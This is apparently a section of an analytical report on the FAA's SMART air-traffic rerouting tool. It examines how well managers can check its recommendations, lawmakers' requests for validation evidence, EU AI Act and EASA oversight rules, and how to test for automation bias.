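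In Michigan Public's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026), FAA administrator Bryan Bedford said that none of the agency's facilities could "see the entire national airspace picture in a unified way", which is the problem SMART is meant to solve. This is a good reason to build the tool, but it also means that a local manager has little ability to independently check a recommendation based on conditions three states away. The manager can judge whether the local airspace can take six more flights, but must largely trust the tool's reason for sending them.

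A wrong recommendation could affect safety even though controllers still separate the aircraft. In a hypothetical example, a sector can comfortably handle 40 flights an hour. SMART predicts 34 and recommends sending six more through the sector to avoid a storm. The local manager sees a total of 40 and agrees, but the forecast was five too low, and 45 arrive. The controllers now have too much traffic, and there is no bad instruction for them to reject. They can ask for flights to be held or sent elsewhere, which will probably prevent an accident, but they have to do so during a busy period, when people check their tools least.

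Staffing affects how easily people can catch wrong advice. In January 2026, the US Government Accountability Office noted that the FAA's hiring and certification of controllers had not kept pace with the growth of air travel (Chappell, 2026). A tool that spreads traffic more evenly could relieve short-staffed facilities, but the people there have less time to question its advice.

### What the reported savings can show

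The FAA said in November that SMART had helped reroute 180 flights since its launch, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel on each. One flight from Tampa to Dallas saved 42 minutes. That adds up to about 30 hours and a little over 14,000 gallons in 50 days, with fewer than four flights rerouted a day.

These figures suggest that some of the recommendations were useful. They do not show how well people reviewed the recommendations, because they count rerouted flights rather than recommendations and give little information about advice that local managers declined. The reported results omit how many recommendations the specialists sent, how many the local managers declined, and any delay to other flights.

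An acceptance rate alone would not show this either. The FAA would also have to work out afterwards which recommendations were good, including those managers declined. That is hard for a reroute nobody flew, but the agency could at least compare the forecast behind each recommendation with the traffic and weather that followed.

The 180 reroutes are also too few to show how often rare failures occur. Even if none had caused trouble, the true rate of trouble could still be as high as about one in 60, at the usual 95% confidence level. Nationwide use will provide more cases, and the results will be much more useful if the FAA also records the rejections.

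### The lawmakers' questions and the FAA's answers

On 9 October, more than two dozen lawmakers asked the FAA to suspend SMART at the Washington airports. They wrote that they had "not seen any safety evaluation and testing reports", nor heard of any effort to train staff to use the tool (Reuters, *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool*, 2026). They also asked how SMART would perform in severe weather or an equipment outage, and who would be responsible if a recommendation contributed to an accident (Ryan, *Lawmakers Seek Pause on FAA AI Tool*, 2026).

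One of them, Don Beyer of Virginia, had been somewhat reassured a week earlier by what he called a "good conversation" with Bedford, according to Graham (2026), in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*. He still signed the request for a pause.

House Democrats separately asked the Government Accountability Office to audit the software. In their letter of 13 October, they said that front-line safety staff apparently had "little to no input" into its development and had received limited training. They also raised the possibility that the AI would invent safety-critical information. Language models are known to do this, but in a tool that predicts traffic, an ordinary forecasting error seems at least as likely to produce bad advice, and it would look just like a good forecast.

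If the staff did have so little input, the FAA missed a chance to learn what the tool leaves out. Controllers and local managers could have pointed out gaps, as pilots did with the traffic at Hanover. They are also the people who would have to recognise the tool's mistakes once it is in use.

The Transportation Department's main answer is that SMART only makes recommendations, that FAA personnel decide whether to use them, and that it neither controls aircraft nor replaces controllers. The agency has also said that the platform does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system. These limits rule out the most alarming possibility, software steering aircraft by itself, and reduce how quickly a mistake could spread. But the lawmakers had asked whether the advice was sound and whether people knew how to judge it, and saying who makes the decision does not answer either question.

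The missing evidence matters more because the FAA extended SMART nationwide early. The lawmakers had asked about a planned 90-day evaluation and the standards the tool would have to meet before wider use. Counted from the launch, the 90 days would have ended on 20 December, but the extension came on day 50, and the FAA's announcement did not address the questions about testing and training. The agency may have had good results by then, and the savings it reported are consistent with that, but the early extension makes it harder for outsiders to know what standard the tool had met.

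Ryan (2026) reports in *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout* that 24 House Democrats wrote on 24 November that they still had no "substantive information proving the system was properly validated". They asked to receive the validation data and outage plans by 30 November. They also raised reports of possible retaliation against FAA employees who had questioned the pace of deployment. If the reports are accurate, they are relevant to whether staff feel free to reject the tool's advice, although they concern criticism of the programme and not managers who decline a particular reroute.

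Mike O'Donnell, a former senior FAA official, took a position between the agency and its critics. He told the Associated Press that the tool could be useful with proper guardrails. But he said there had to be a way to verify what it was doing, and that people should not trust it too much until it had proved itself repeatedly.

Human review suits SMART in some ways. Managers usually have more time than a pilot with a collision warning, wrongly rejecting a reroute wastes only minutes, and controllers keep aircraft separated whatever the plan. The weak point is that the last people to review the advice may have to judge a national forecast from what they can see of one region.

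### What European rules ask for

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Its requirements closely match the conditions for a useful final say. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, detect malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override that output. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article describes as a tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on a system's output.

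The awareness that the last requirement calls for may not change behaviour much. Skitka's crews made fewer commission errors after training that explained the errors, but they still made many. A developer could accurately warn every user about automation bias and provide a working override button, and some users could still accept most of the bad advice.

Article 14 applies only indirectly to equipment covered by the EU's main aviation safety regulation. When the European Commission makes aviation rules about AI safety components, it must take the Act's standards for high-risk systems into account. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is responsible for turning the general principles into criteria that aircraft manufacturers and air traffic providers can show they meet. In November 2025 it published a proposal for consultation, NPA 2025-07, on how applicants could show that an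 AI system is trustworthy.

EASA sorts AI systems by how people and software share the work:

| Level | Relationship | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1A | The AI adds to what a person can perceive or analyse | Highlighting two aircraft in conflict |
| 1B | The AI supports a person's decision | Recommending a turn |
| 2A | The person and the AI cooperate, with the AI carrying out tasks under the person's direction | Flying a route change that the crew has approved |
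| 2B | The person and the AI collaborate on a shared goal and adjust to each other | Working out a diversion together and dividing up the tasks |
| 3 | The AI decides and acts with little or no human supervision | Resolving conflicts by itself |

The examples are illustrative and do not come from EASA. The proposal deals with Levels 1 and 2, where a person still has a substantial role. Its human-factors provisions include how a system explains its output and shares tasks with its users.

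The levels help regulators ask for more evidence as software takes on more work. They are less useful for predicting whether a person will catch a mistake because, like the National Research Council's ten-level scale, they do not measure how much time and evidence the person has for disagreeing with the software. An applicant would have to show both separately from the level.

In *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, Barry Kirwan argues that a general principle of human oversight will not be enough. Kirwan sets out detailed requirements that designers can work from before a system exists, on subjects including roles, communication, training and what happens when the AI fails. But a long list encourages people to tick off each item, and a system can pass many separate checks and still lead a busy controller to accept a bad turn suggested by the AI.

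The International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) and the European Cockpit Association (ECA) oppose using automation to reduce airliner crews below two pilots. A second pilot shares the workload, takes over if the first becomes ill, and can fly the aircraft while the first investigates a doubtful recommendation. In Skitka's experiment, working with a second person did not help students catch more of the aid's mistakes, but this is better evidence about how two pilots should work together than about whether both are needed. If both check the same recommendation on the same screen, the second check may add little, so one of them should consult a different source.

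### Testing behaviour and inspecting documents

Regulators can check some of these requirements by reading documents. For others, a document shows only that the developer has provided something, and regulators would have to watch people use the system to learn whether it works.

| Requirement | What documents can show | What a test of behaviour could show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Users can override the advice | The system has a reject function and the rules allow its use | Whether people can reject advice and finish the task another way in heavy traffic |
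| Users know about automation bias | They attended the training | How many deliberately wrong recommendations they accept |
| Users understand the system's limits | The manual lists them | Whether users can predict which cases it will get wrong |
| Explanations are useful | The system displays them | Whether people accept right advice more often, and wrong advice less often, when they have them |
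| The service can continue in an outage | There is a contingency plan | Whether staff can carry it out when the tool stops without notice |
| Someone is accountable | The rules say who | Little, except whether staff know the answer |
| Staff took part in the design | Records of meetings and changes | Little |

The lawmakers' questions about SMART fall on both sides of this table. The FAA could answer the accountability question with a written rule. It would need results from a simulation, or from a trial in which nobody acted on SMART's advice, to show that managers can judge the recommendations.

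Like the fair test of automation bias described earlier, this test would need a known mix of right and wrong recommendations, and it should use realistic workloads and give participants the same information they would have on duty. The wrong recommendations have to resemble mistakes the software actually makes. With a learned system, testers may have to collect those mistakes from earlier trials, because nobody can list them all in advance.

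The test also has to be large enough. If managers caught 27 of 30 wrong recommendations (90%), their true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 73% to 98%. Because people pay less attention to a system that has worked well for months, a good score in the first week would not show how they will perform after a year. An operator could check this by occasionally inserting wrong recommendations into routine simulator training and comparing the results over time.
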